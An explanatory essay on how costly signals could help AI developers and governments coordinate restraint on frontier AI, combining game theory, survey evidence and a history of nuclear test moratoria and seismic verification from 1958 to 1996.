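# Costly signals and coordination on catastrophic AI risk

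## What makes a signal costly and when it changes a rival's mind

A costly signal is a statement or act whose drawbacks make it less attractive to a sender who does not mean it. Economists formalised the idea in the 1970s to explain how buyers can learn about qualities that only the seller knows. Scholars of international relations later used it to explain how governments convince one another that a threat or promise is sincere. It also applies to a narrower problem in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). Frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI systems) and the governments behind them might each prefer that everyone slow down, but might still press ahead because they cannot tell whether their rivals would do the same.

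In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a game-theoretic paper that starts from his proposal, notes that the heads of several other American AI firms soon voiced support. It also notes that each firm may be reluctant to slow down because it expects a rival to press ahead.

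Public agreement does little to remove that obstacle. Some developers, which game theorists would call cautious types, would slow down if their rivals did. Racing types would use their rivals' slowdown to get ahead. Both have a reason to say they favour pacing, and outsiders cannot tell which is which.

### Two games that look alike

Whether any signal can help depends on what the developers want. Take two developers, each of which either restrains its work or races, and give one of them these illustrative payoffs, where higher is better:

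| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 3 | 2 |

This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. A developer with these payoffs does best by matching its rival. If the rival shows restraint, restraint yields 4 and racing yields 3. If the rival races, racing yields 2 and restraint yields 0. When both developers have these payoffs, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. Once they are racing, neither gains by stopping alone, although both would be better off if both stopped.

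If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing now gives the developer 5 rather than 4 against a restrained rival and 2 rather than 0 against a racing one. The developer therefore races whatever it believes about its rival, and no signal of the rival's good intentions can change its choice. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) describes the usual models of mistrust between states in the same terms, with each side unsure whether the other has stag-hunt or prisoner's-dilemma preferences. Here, the cautious type gets 3 from racing alone and the racing type gets 5.

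The cautious type's choice depends on $p$, the probability it assigns to its rival's restraint. Restraint yields $4p$ on average, and racing yields $3p + 2(1-p) = 2 + p$. Restraint is therefore at least as good when $4p \ge 2 + p$, or $p \ge 2/3$. The threshold is above one half because a developer that wrongly trusts its rival and restrains alone ends up 2 points worse off than if it had raced, while one that wrongly suspects its rival and races forgoes only 1 point. If restraining alone were worth −2 instead of 0, the threshold would rise to 4/5.

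The probability $p$ concerns what the rival will do, and even a cautious rival will race if it doubts the developer facing it. If a cautious rival would restrain nine times in ten, the developer has to be about 74 percent sure that the rival is cautious before restraint is its better choice. Each side therefore usually has to reassure the other. For simplicity, the calculations below assume that a cautious rival reciprocates.

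It is an open question which of the two games frontier developers are playing. Formal models only show what follows from assumed payoffs, so the percentages here are not forecasts. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), laboratories compete for a prize while sharing a risk of catastrophe. In the baseline, the probability of catastrophe is 75.0 percent when they race and 4.1 percent when they all adopt a common research share chosen to maximise their joint payoff. If they still race but each must spend 25 percent on safety, the risk falls only to 53.6 percent. If just one laboratory adopts the coordinated share, its rivals slow down, but only part of the way. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose a speed between zero and one at every moment while a threshold of safe capability rises at a fixed rate. A race remains an equilibrium even if safety research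 advances almost as fast as the firms can. Both models give reason to doubt that one firm's unexplained restraint, or faster safety research alone, would lead the other firms to show restraint too.

### How far a signal moves a belief

Suppose a cautious developer puts the chance that its rival is also cautious at 0.4. That is below two-thirds, so it races. The rival then does something noticeable, such as holding back a finished model. Suppose cautious types do this with probability 0.9 and racing types with probability 0.3. By Bayes' rule, the developer's new estimate is

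$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.36}{0.54} = \frac{2}{3},$$

which just reaches the threshold.

The signal's strength depends entirely on the ratio of 0.9 to 0.3. If racing types held models back with probability 0.45, the estimate would rise only to 0.57 and the race would go on. If both types did so equally often, the estimate would stay at 0.4 however much money the act cost. If the rival does not send the signal, the estimate falls from 0.4 to about 0.09. A more suspicious developer, starting from 0.2, would need a signal that cautious types send eight times as often as racing types.

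The cost a sender actually bears is a poor guide to the strength of a signal. According to Yoder, a credible signal must be costly to a hypothetical dishonest sender but need not be costly to an honest one.

### When a delay separates the types

A separating signal is one that the cautious type sends and the racing type does not. Suppose a developer hopes to send one by delaying a model for $n$ weeks. Each week costs a cautious type $c_C$ and a racing type $c_R$. If the rival comes to trust the developer, a cautious type gains $G_C$ and a racing type gains $G_R$. The delay separates them when

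$$n\,c_C \le G_C \quad \text{and} \quad n\,c_R \ge G_R.$$

The cautious type must find the delay worth its price, and the racing type must find that it is not. The number of weeks therefore has to lie between $G_R/c_R$ and $G_C/c_C$, and such a number exists only if

$$\frac{c_R}{c_C} \ge \frac{G_R}{G_C}.$$

For a delay to work as a signal of caution, the racing type must lose more from each week of it than the cautious type does, by at least the same ratio as it gains more from being trusted. If the racing type gains twice as much from trust, for example, it must lose at least twice as much from each week of delay.

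That proportion is usually above one, because a developer that intends to exploit its rival's trust gains more from winning it than a cautious developer does. In the payoffs used earlier, winning trust moves a cautious developer from a joint race to joint restraint, which raises its payoff from 2 to 4. A racing developer moves from a joint race to racing alone, which raises its payoff from 2 to 5.

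An example with invented numbers shows that delay can fail to separate the two types even when it hurts the racing type more. Suppose the gains are 5 for the cautious type and 8 for the racing type, and each week of delay reduces them by 0.8 and 1.2 respectively. The cautious type would accept at most 6.25 weeks of delay, and the racing type at most 6.67. The racing type would therefore find it worthwhile to copy any delay the cautious type would accept.

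Without inspectors to confirm that training has stopped, a racing developer can publicly postpone a release while privately training its next model, so it loses relatively little from each week of delay. Inspections would force it to give up progress it values. If its weekly loss rises to 3, it will tolerate only 2.67 weeks, and any whole number of weeks from three to six works as a signal. A cautious developer would choose three, giving up 2.4 to gain 5.

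The same inspectors may also disrupt the cautious developer's work or expose its trade secrets. If its weekly cost rose above about 1.67, three weeks would cost it more than 5 and the window would close again. Inspection helps a signal only to the extent that it costs a developer with something to hide more than it costs a cautious one.

### Cheap talk and four kinds of cost

Cheap talk is a message that costs nothing to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked. It can carry information when both sides want the truth to come out. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock 2023) begins with an example in which a sender sees how a coin has landed, a receiver does not, and both gain if the receiver guesses right. With some feedback, they settle on a shared code. Cheap talk works less well between rival developers. A racing type wants its rival to restrain itself. A cautious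 type that has already decided to race wants the same, because in the payoffs above it gets 3 instead of 2 if the rival does so. Both types would therefore say "we will slow down" if saying it were enough to make the rival restrain itself.

Rosenstock argues that statements of ethical commitment cannot signal ethical intent on their own. To do so, they would have to correlate reliably with ethical behaviour among those who make them. Rosenstock calls this problem fakeability, meaning how easily a sender can produce the signal without doing what it is supposed to stand for.

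International relations scholars long worked with two ways of making signals costly, both set out by the political scientist James Fearon in 1997. Tying hands means making a public commitment that is costly only if the sender breaks it. A sunk cost is one the sender incurs at the outset and never recovers. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether its later conduct affects the cost. Combining these two distinctions gives four mechanisms, and Quek named the two that were missing. Installment costs are ones the sender must keep incurring in the future whatever happens. Reducible costs are ones it incurs at the outset but can offset by what it does later.

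*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied all four to AI through case studies of military AI, "democratic AI" (AI policy built around human rights and privacy), and companies' decisions about releasing language models, including Anthropic's delay of its chatbot Claude.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct | An AI example from CSET |
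|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Only a sender that breaks its word pays | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk cost | At the outset | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment cost | Later, once or repeatedly | None | Accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible cost | At the outset | The sender can offset the price | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

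CSET defines a costly signal as one for which the sender suffers a political, reputational or monetary loss if it backs down or fails to follow through. Read strictly, this definition covers little besides tying hands, because a sender bears sunk and installment costs even if it keeps its word. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) shows that the difference matters a good deal when a state wants to prove restraint. The paper goes through the four mechanisms in turn, considering how the United States could use them to convince other powers that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival.

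Sunk costs are poor signals of restraint. An aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from calming its adversaries, since it keeps its chance to dominate them later, so it will pay any price that a restrained state would pay and then wait. Sunk costs also fail the separation condition. If an expense falls equally on both types, the ratio of costs is one, which is too low to match a ratio of gains above one. A testing laboratory, for example, costs a racing company as much as it costs a cautious one, and it may be useful to both, which weakens the signal further. Patell and Guest make this point about research into getting models to follow written rules: developers and governments want that research anyway, so their spending on it reveals little unless it exceeds what they would have spent by default.

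Patell and Guest argue that installment costs have the same weakness, because the sender bears them however it behaves. Quek adds that a sender may be able to stop paying. Some installments are practically irrevocable, as when dismantling a military base would cost more than keeping it. Others need a further promise before the payments are believable. Chip accounting would probably need such a promise unless someone outside the company controlled the equipment.

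Tying hands is attractive because an honest sender never incurs the penalty. But the penalty has to outweigh what a racing type would gain by breaking its word, and somebody has to notice the breach. If breaking a promise is worth 8 to the racing type and there is a 50% chance that nobody finds out, the penalty must be at least 16. Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary reputational penalties could match the gains from a decisive lead in AI.

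They rate reducible costs more highly, though the mechanism has to be reversed to provide reassurance. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters, which cost money now but would make a later war less damaging, so a threat to fight becomes more credible. A sender offering reassurance should instead recover its money by *not* fighting. One of their suggestions is escrow, where a third party holds assets that the United States would lose if it broke its commitment. The United States might house a large number of AI chips in a jurisdiction over which it has little control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them. This avoids having to decide when to return the deposit, after which the sender could break its commitment without losing it. However, a deposit that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country made rich by AI, and a country willing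 to attack its adversaries might also take the chips back by force.

Real acts tend to combine these mechanisms. Quek finds sunk costs, audience costs and installment costs together in President Kennedy's naval blockade of Cuba in 1962. A developer that pauses training likewise loses some computing time for good, falls behind for as long as the pause lasts, and, if it has announced conditions for resuming, stakes its reputation on keeping to them. Each of these costs may affect a cautious developer differently from a racing one, so a rival learns more from the individual costs than from their total.

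### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

Most of this theory developed from the study of threats. A government that threatens war wants its opponent to think it is more determined than it may be. Reassurance means signalling that one will not exploit the other side's restraint, so a government is tempted to seem more harmless than it is. Yoder recounts a distinction drawn by Andrew Kydd, whose work on trust between states is central to the field, between bargaining, which is about how states resolve a known conflict of interest, and reassurance, which is about how they avoid having one.

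Yoder argues that reassurance is systematically harder, partly because of who bears the cost. A government that means to fight can say so publicly at no cost, and even the money it spends on weapons improves its chance of winning. A government that wants peace has few such options. Cutting its forces leaves it more exposed to the state it is reassuring and to everyone else. An arms control treaty proves its goodwill only if the terms favour the other side, since a hostile state would gladly sign a treaty that was even or in its own favour. Kydd suggested that leaders could bind themselves by publicly embracing a pacifist ideology, but Yoder replies that this would also hamper them against hostile third parties.

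Much the same logic applies to AI companies. A developer that pauses to reassure one competitor falls behind all its competitors, including those that have promised nothing. If honest developers can therefore send only small signals, their rivals will mostly see small signals, which a developer that intends to race can copy.

Changes in power make matters worse. A rising state that wants to overturn the existing order has good reason to behave well while it is weak, because early hostility would provoke opposition. Yoder uses this to explain why American observers found China's cooperative conduct in the early 2000s so hard to interpret, since a hostile China and a friendly one would have acted alike. Patell and Guest expect the same problem with AI, where a country's conduct before it has a decisive advantage may reveal little about its conduct afterwards. They distinguish this from what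 they call the type shift problem, in which the sender's aims themselves change. Leaders may want different things once they gain power, or they may leave, and even a completely honest signal from a cautious leadership does not bind its successors.

The motive behind a cooperative act can also be unclear. Yoder lists four possible motives for China's push in the South China Sea, from natural resources to national identity, each with different implications for the United States. Similarly, a developer might delay an AI model because it fears what the model can do. It might also be short of chips or unhappy with the product, and would then have good reason to describe the delay as caution.

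Yoder leaves open the possibility of reassurance and concedes that how often honest signals are costly is an empirical question. The argument draws on mechanisms that scholars have already identified, and there may be others. Patell and Guest add a reason to try. Adversaries who are unsure whether a decisive advantage is achievable need only enough reassurance to keep them from taking drastic action, much as the cautious developer above needed two-thirds confidence, not certainty.

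### What people infer from costly signals

Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults, recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk in December 2017. All of them read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war unless Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Chance determined which kind of cost each respondent read about and whether its size was 0, 2 or 10, on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". Respondents then rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out its threat. The average ratings were:

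| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) | High cost against none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | p < 0.001 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | p = 0.035 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | p = 0.147 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | p < 0.001 |

For three of the four mechanisms, a small cost did not raise credibility. Average credibility even fell slightly, though the drop could be due to chance. This fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal reveals a lack of resolve, because a determined sender would have accepted a higher cost. Only reducible costs raised credibility at both the low and high levels.

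Quek concludes that every mechanism can improve credibility when the cost is high. The support is thin for installment costs, because the high-cost rating differs detectably from the low-cost one (p = 0.040) but not from the rating of a threat without any cost. All four groups in the first column read about a threat without any cost, yet their ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45, a wider gap than a high sunk cost produced. The wording evidently mattered a lot, and part of the steep rise for reducible costs comes from its low starting point.

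An earlier experiment by Quek, from 2016, is more troubling for anyone who hopes to slow a race with costly signals. Participants played signalling games for real incentives, and chance assigned some senders high resolve. Those senders were more likely to pay a sunk cost, as the theory predicts, so the signal contained information about resolve. Receivers did not use that information, and gave way equally often with or without the costly signal. A threat that cost nothing deterred 51 percent of receivers online and 56 percent in a laboratory at MIT. The cost in those games was low, equivalent to the 2 in the later study, which may explain some of the difference. Survey experiments by Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon in 2018 did find that sinking costs and tying hands made threats more credible.

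None of these experiments involved AI, and they all concerned threats. The respondents in the 2017 study were also bystanders with nothing at stake. Quek notes that Yarhi-Milo and colleagues found that an elite sample reacted much as the public did, which gives some support for using ordinary adults as respondents. We can still only guess whether a chief executive or a security official would read a competitor's pause in the same way.

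### Do audience costs exist?

Tying one's hands in public works only if someone punishes a broken commitment. In 1994, Fearon called this penalty an audience cost, which a leader suffers at home for escalating a crisis and then backing down. He argued that democratic leaders face larger audience costs and can therefore send more believable signals. For a company, the audience might be its staff, customers or investors.

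Survey experiments have repeatedly found that people say they disapprove of leaders who back down, but the historical record gives the theory less support. Marc Trachtenberg, as quoted by Quek, examined a dozen great-power crises and found "little evidence" that audience costs were crucial in any of them. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that leaders seldom make threats clear enough for backing down to be obvious, and that voters care more about the policy than about consistency. Other experiments suggest that leaders can reduce the penalty by explaining that circumstances or the national interest required a change of course.

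Defenders of the theory answer that the penalty would be hard to see even if it were real. Leaders who expect to be punished for breaking promises will avoid breaking them, so historians will find few examples. The reply is fair, but it makes the theory hard to refute and offers little help to a government or company trying to estimate the penalty for breaking a particular promise.

Findings conflict on whether audience costs make promises of restraint credible. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei which concluded that they can. Yoder cites experiments in which audience costs were weaker for assurances than for threats or did not appear at all, and attributes this to voters, who tend to be hawkish and rarely object when a leader abandons a concession to a rival. Investors who would profit if a company resumed racing seem similarly unlikely to object if it broke a promise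 of restraint. The company's employees might react quite differently, especially if they joined because of the promise, so it matters which audience can punish a broken promise and whether it wants to.

### Signalling, commitment and verification

Discussions of restraint tend to mix up the problems of signalling, commitment and verification. Signalling gives the receiver information about what the sender wants now. Commitment changes what will be in the sender's interest later. Verification means checking whether the other side keeps to an agreement, using methods that side cannot easily defeat. Patell and Guest distinguish signalling from commitment by asking what would happen if states had full information about one another. If conflict would then disappear, honest signals are enough, but if one side would still have an incentive to break its word, somebody has to change that side's options.

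In the payoffs given at the beginning, a racing type gets 5 by racing alone, and no information will change its mind. Suppose it accepts a binding commitment, an obligation in law or treaty with agreed consequences, and racing alone now brings a penalty of 2 that is sure to be imposed. Its payoff from racing alone falls to 3, which puts it in the assurance game, where its choice depends on what it believes about its rival. If inspectors would catch it only half the time, the penalty has to be 4 to have the same effect. Without any means of detection, its payoff stays at 5.

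Inspectors can verify that a data centre is idle, but this does not oblige anyone to keep it idle. Patell and Guest consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make a feared act difficult or impossible, such as building AI systems that reliably refuse to help with it. To trust such a guarantee, an adversary would need to be confident about the systems it knows of and confident that no others are hidden. Ruling out hidden systems could require tracking most of a country's large computing facilities.

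A signal can matter before any of that exists, if it persuades a rival that negotiating is worth the trouble. It can also be misread. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments or from firms in other countries. A foreign ministry may interpret a delay meant for competitors as evidence of a dangerous new capability.

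### Five questions for any case

When a company or government claims to have shown restraint, five questions help to establish what its act could have told anyone.

1. **Who is the receiver?** Competitors, employees, regulators and foreign governments start from different beliefs and can respond in different ways. An act that reassures staff may leave a rival's estimate where it was.

2. **What did it cost?** The relevant figure is the difference from what the sender would have done anyway. A delay forced by a shortage of chips has no price as a signal, however much revenue it loses.

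3. **Would a racing type have paid it?** This is the $0.3$ in the Bayesian example and usually the hardest number to estimate. A racing developer may pay a good deal for favourable publicity, lighter regulation or a rival's pause.

4. **Could outsiders observe it?** A private sacrifice may be perfectly sincere and still move nobody's belief. Where the only evidence is the sender's own account, much of the signal falls back into cheap talk.

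5. **What did receivers do?** Praise is cheap as well. The stronger evidence is a rival that slowed down, accepted inspection or made a costly offer in return, and did so because of the signal and not for reasons it already had.

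## The nuclear test ban: moratoria, seismologists and the treaties that followed

Between 1958 and 1996 the nuclear powers stopped testing several times, sometimes together and sometimes alone, while scientists worked out how to detect cheating. Archives on both sides have partly opened, so historians can compare what one government meant by its restraint with how the other interpreted it.

Stopping nuclear tests was a sacrifice because weapon designers depended on them. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty), quote a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who called testing "intimately intertwined" with design. Public pressure to stop came from fallout. In 1954 an American test with the force of 15 million tons of TNT contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously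 ill.

### The experts in Geneva

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. It had finished a very large series of tests nine days earlier, and the United States was due to begin one within weeks. President Eisenhower dismissed the offer as a gimmick. The offer was a weak signal because even a Soviet government with no interest in a lasting ban would have gained from making it.

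Eisenhower wanted technical experts to meet first. Delegates from eight countries attended the Conference of Experts in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* describes it as in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West. The experts soon agreed that instruments could detect tests in the atmosphere from sound, radio waves and radioactive debris, and tests in the ocean from underwater sound.

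Underground tests were much harder. A deep explosion releases no debris, which leaves only seismic waves, and earthquakes produce those too. The one method of telling them apart that the experts accepted relied on the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, whereas an earthquake should make it move down at some of them. To judge how well this would work, the experts had data from a single underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada in 1957. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT.)

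The size of the network depended on how small a test it had to detect. An American study concluded that identifying 90 percent of events of one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts and thought existing earthquake stations would be enough for underground tests. Both sides accepted a British compromise of 160 to 170 land-based posts, which its author, William Penney, expected to identify 90 percent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100. The conference did not settle who could send inspectors. Western governments wanted every suspicious event to trigger an inspection, while the Soviet Union wanted each member of the control commission to have a veto.

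The day after the conference closed, Eisenhower proposed starting treaty negotiations on 31 October and promised not to test for a year from that date unless the Soviet Union did. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, accepted the date. All three powers tested heavily in the two months before the talks. The moratorium was an installment cost that started low, because each power entered it with fresh results to analyse.

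### How the first moratorium ended

Data from the last American tests before the halt soon complicated the talks. In January 1959 the American delegation reported that the data made underground explosions look harder to identify than the experts had thought, and that the Geneva network would reach its 90 percent standard at about 20 kilotons instead of five. Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion.

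Then Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation worked out that a tester could muffle a bomb by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. He thought it might weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. An American review panel considered a tenfold reduction in apparent yield more likely. Soviet delegates asked why a country serious about an agreement would spend money working out how to evade it.

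Romney's figures were badly wrong. By the early 1970s, according to Richards and Zavales, it was clear that the number of such earthquakes was approximately zero. Nobody could show that in 1959, and better data might not have settled the matter, because governments were asking seismologists how much uncertainty was acceptable. Richards and Zavales point out that this is a political question.

By 1960 the two sides were arguing over how many inspections to allow each year. According to a chronology in Time, the United States suggested 20 and the Soviet Union countered with three. They had not agreed when the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. On 5 September President John F. Kennedy ordered American underground tests to resume, and before the end of October the Soviet Union had exploded a bomb with an estimated force of 50 megatons. Burr and Montford (2003) attribute the end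 of the moratorium to pressure for testing on both sides. In November the Soviet Union withdrew its offer of inspections, and in January 1962 it walked out of the talks after 353 meetings.

The halt lasted almost three years without a treaty or inspectors. But American officials remembered mainly how it ended, and they later held that against a more serious Soviet offer.

### Kennedy's pledge and the treaty of 1963

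In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy said the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. "We will not be the first to resume," he said. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes him as adding that the declaration was no substitute for a binding treaty but might help to achieve one. Just over six weeks later, negotiators in Moscow initialled the Limited (or Partial) Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it on 5 August.

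Kennedy gave up rather little by making the pledge, although a newspaper in Ohio called the speech an "appeasement cue". A Soviet test would have released him from his promise, and he remained free to test underground. The pledge covered atmospheric tests, where a breach would be easiest to notice. Anyone with the right instruments could detect one, so the Soviet government did not have to trust him.

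A sacrifice that small probably did not change many minds in Moscow, because Khrushchev already wanted an agreement. According to American University's *JFK's AU Speech* (2013), he had written to Kennedy about seven months earlier that the time had come to end nuclear tests once and for all. Kennedy could also announce in the speech that high-level talks on a comprehensive ban would soon begin in Moscow, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The day after the treaty was initialled, Khrushchev told the American negotiator Averell Harriman that Kennedy's speech was the best by an American president since Roosevelt. That is some evidence that the tone helped, although he had every reason to be gracious after concluding a treaty. The pledge seems to have eased an agreement that both leaders wanted and could reach quickly once they left out underground tests.

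The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain left underground tests out of the 1963 treaty partly because they thought seismologists could not monitor them well enough. Richards and Zavales say this belief "helped strongly" to prevent a comprehensive ban, even though the leaders of all three countries apparently favoured one. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week, and the treaty did not constrain the superpowers' weapons development. Yet by the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963. The network that governments discussed between 1958 and 1960 would have been about ten times better than that standard if they had built it.

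This is the best evidence in the nuclear case for building verification early, but it does not prove that a working network would have produced a comprehensive ban in 1963. The pressures for testing that had ended the moratorium remained, and the Soviet Union had recently ruled out inspections.

### Gorbachev's moratorium of 1985–87

Mikhail Gorbachev gave up more than Kennedy had and got less in return, at least at first. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research study, reconstructs the episode from documents and memoirs. In late July 1985 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States stopped too. The United States kept testing, but he renewed the moratorium several times. After an American test on 10 April 1986,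 the Soviet news agency Tass announced that the moratorium was over, but Gorbachev extended it again after the Chernobyl nuclear accident (The Christian Science Monitor, *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban*). The moratorium lasted about 19 months, during which the United States conducted more than 20 tests.

Seismographs abroad had been recording Soviet underground explosions for years, so American officials could tell that the large ones had stopped. It was harder to judge how much the Soviet Union had given up by halting, and they thought it was very little. Some believed that the Soviet Union had tested unusually often just before the halt. President Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and that a mutual halt would stop the United States from catching up. The two countries were also at different stages of weapons development. The United States had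 been modernising its weapons since 1981, while Soviet modernisation had slowed so much that the country began only one new strategic missile programme that decade.

Some officials also suspected that Gorbachev was trying to hold back the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for missile defence. They may have been partly right. A Soviet paper prepared for the 1986 Reykjavik summit describes how limits on testing could restrict American work on directed-energy and space weapons. To Washington, then, the moratorium looked like something a state intent on racing would do as readily as a cautious one. If so, it gave almost no information about which kind of state the Soviet Union was.

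The way Gorbachev announced the moratorium did not help its reception. He wrote to Reagan privately one day and went public the next, which Jack Matlock, later the American ambassador in Moscow, called typical Soviet procedure when no agreement was expected. To counter the announcement, the White House quickly invited Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada, and Tass dismissed the invitation as a distraction. Matlock recalls that many of his colleagues, remembering 1961, were determined "never to be taken in again" by a moratorium without verification.

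The United States would probably have kept testing even if the Soviet halt had been better presented and better verified, because Reagan had prisoner's-dilemma preferences and wanted to test however well the Soviet Union reassured him. He concluded in December 1985 that the United States would have to test for as long as it and its allies relied on nuclear weapons for their security. A government statement that month (Reagan Library, 1985) called a comprehensive ban a long-term objective, to be reached in the context of deep arms reductions, much better verification, a better balance of conventional forces and less need for deterrence. Gorbachev offered on-site verification, but the White House replied that its position "has not changed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Extend A-Test Ban--as Long as U.S. Refrains*.

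So the difference between 1963 and 1985 probably had more to do with what the receiver wanted than with how much the sender gave up. Two cases cannot establish this, because the halts also covered different kinds of test and followed very different preparations.

Bidgood and Revill credit Gorbachev's moratorium with later helping to revive talks on testing limits. They cite the political scientist Alan Collins, who argued that maintaining it despite American resistance began to reduce Western distrust. This makes sense in signalling terms, because a government that only wanted publicity could have had most of it in the first few months, so each further month without tests was harder to explain as a bid for publicity. In December 1986, a Soviet statement reported by the Los Angeles Times (1986) listed 24 American tests during the halt and warned that unilateral restraint could not last indefinitely.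 The moratorium ended in February 1987, after another American test.

### Seismometers near Semipalatinsk

While the moratorium was still in force, a group of scientists tried to address the American objection about verification. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place three seismic stations around the main nuclear test site in each country. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) describes the aim as showing that verification was no obstacle to a moratorium or a ban.

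Researchers from the University of California, San Diego, the University of Nevada, Reno, and the University of Colorado set up the first station in Kazakhstan on 9 July, according to Berger, Brune and colleagues in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. One of the three sites was less than 100 miles from the Semipalatinsk test site. American scientists were to stay there in rotating teams of two, and Soviet scientists were to work at the stations in Nevada. A Soviet decision from the same day, *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), instructed the foreign ministry to tell Washington that the Soviet government supported the arrangement.

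Allowing foreign instruments beside a test site was a signal that, unlike the moratorium, would harm a government planning secret tests much more than an honest one.

The American scientists said that even very small explosions would now be detectable. The Soviet Union was not testing in 1986, so the stations had no nuclear explosions to record there and were first used to show how seismic waves travel through the region's rock. Until then, Western seismologists had relied mostly on distant instruments. According to a grant summary on Grantome, the nearest recordings outside the Soviet literature came from Iran, Afghanistan and India, and the waves had crossed tectonically active regions on the way.

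Local geology matters because seismologists work out the size of an explosion from its seismic magnitude $m$, and the conversion differs from site to site. For a yield of $Y$ kilotons, Richards and Zavales give these formulas, published in 1981 and 1992:

$$m = 3.92 + 0.81\log_{10}Y \quad \text{(Nevada)}$$

$$m = 4.45 + 0.75\log_{10}Y \quad \text{(Semipalatinsk)}$$

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. A test of that size at Semipalatinsk would have a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would get roughly 470 kilotons and conclude that the Soviet Union had exceeded the limit by a factor of three.

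Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* notes that the 1974 treaty was stuck in the US Senate amid arguments about Soviet cheating. The Russian researchers Amramina and Pilipenko, in *Советско-американский проект* ("The Soviet-American Project"), credit the seismologists with showing that the accusations were mistaken and getting the stalled negotiations moving.

The NRDC project deserves some credit for the progress on verification, but perhaps less than has been claimed for it. Moscow approved the project's monitoring stations shortly before the two governments agreed in principle to discuss verification, as the Los Angeles Times' *It's Encouraging* noted at the time. However, Reagan had already proposed reciprocal visits to test sites in 1984, and the moratorium was also creating pressure. Government experts met six times between July 1986 and July 1987. In 1988 each side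 measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, and in 1990 both countries ratified the 1974 treaty. The project made it hard to argue that the Soviet Union would never admit foreign monitors, but it did not persuade the Reagan administration to stop testing.

### A network before a mandate

Another group of seismologists had by then been at work for ten years. Console's *The GSE Story* recounts that the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts in July 1976, after Sweden submitted papers on international monitoring. Its members began by reviewing research, then designed and tested parts of a monitoring system, and eventually ran full-scale trials of the seismic network. Governments could take part without committing to a ban. The work also kept expertise together, and Frode Ringdal of the Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR served as the group's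 scientific secretary for all of its twenty years.

Negotiators did not receive a mandate for a comprehensive treaty until the end of 1993, some 17 years after the group began. Under the mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, they were to take the group's work into account. Talks opened in January 1994, and the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty 32 months later, on 10 September 1996. The talks that began in 1958 had lasted longer than that without agreement on how to monitor underground tests. Corden writes that nearly four decades of research on detection had laid the groundwork for the treaty's verification system. The system's seismic network has 50 stations that send data continuously and 120 that send it on request, for a total of 170, which is coincidentally the size of the network under discussion in 1960.

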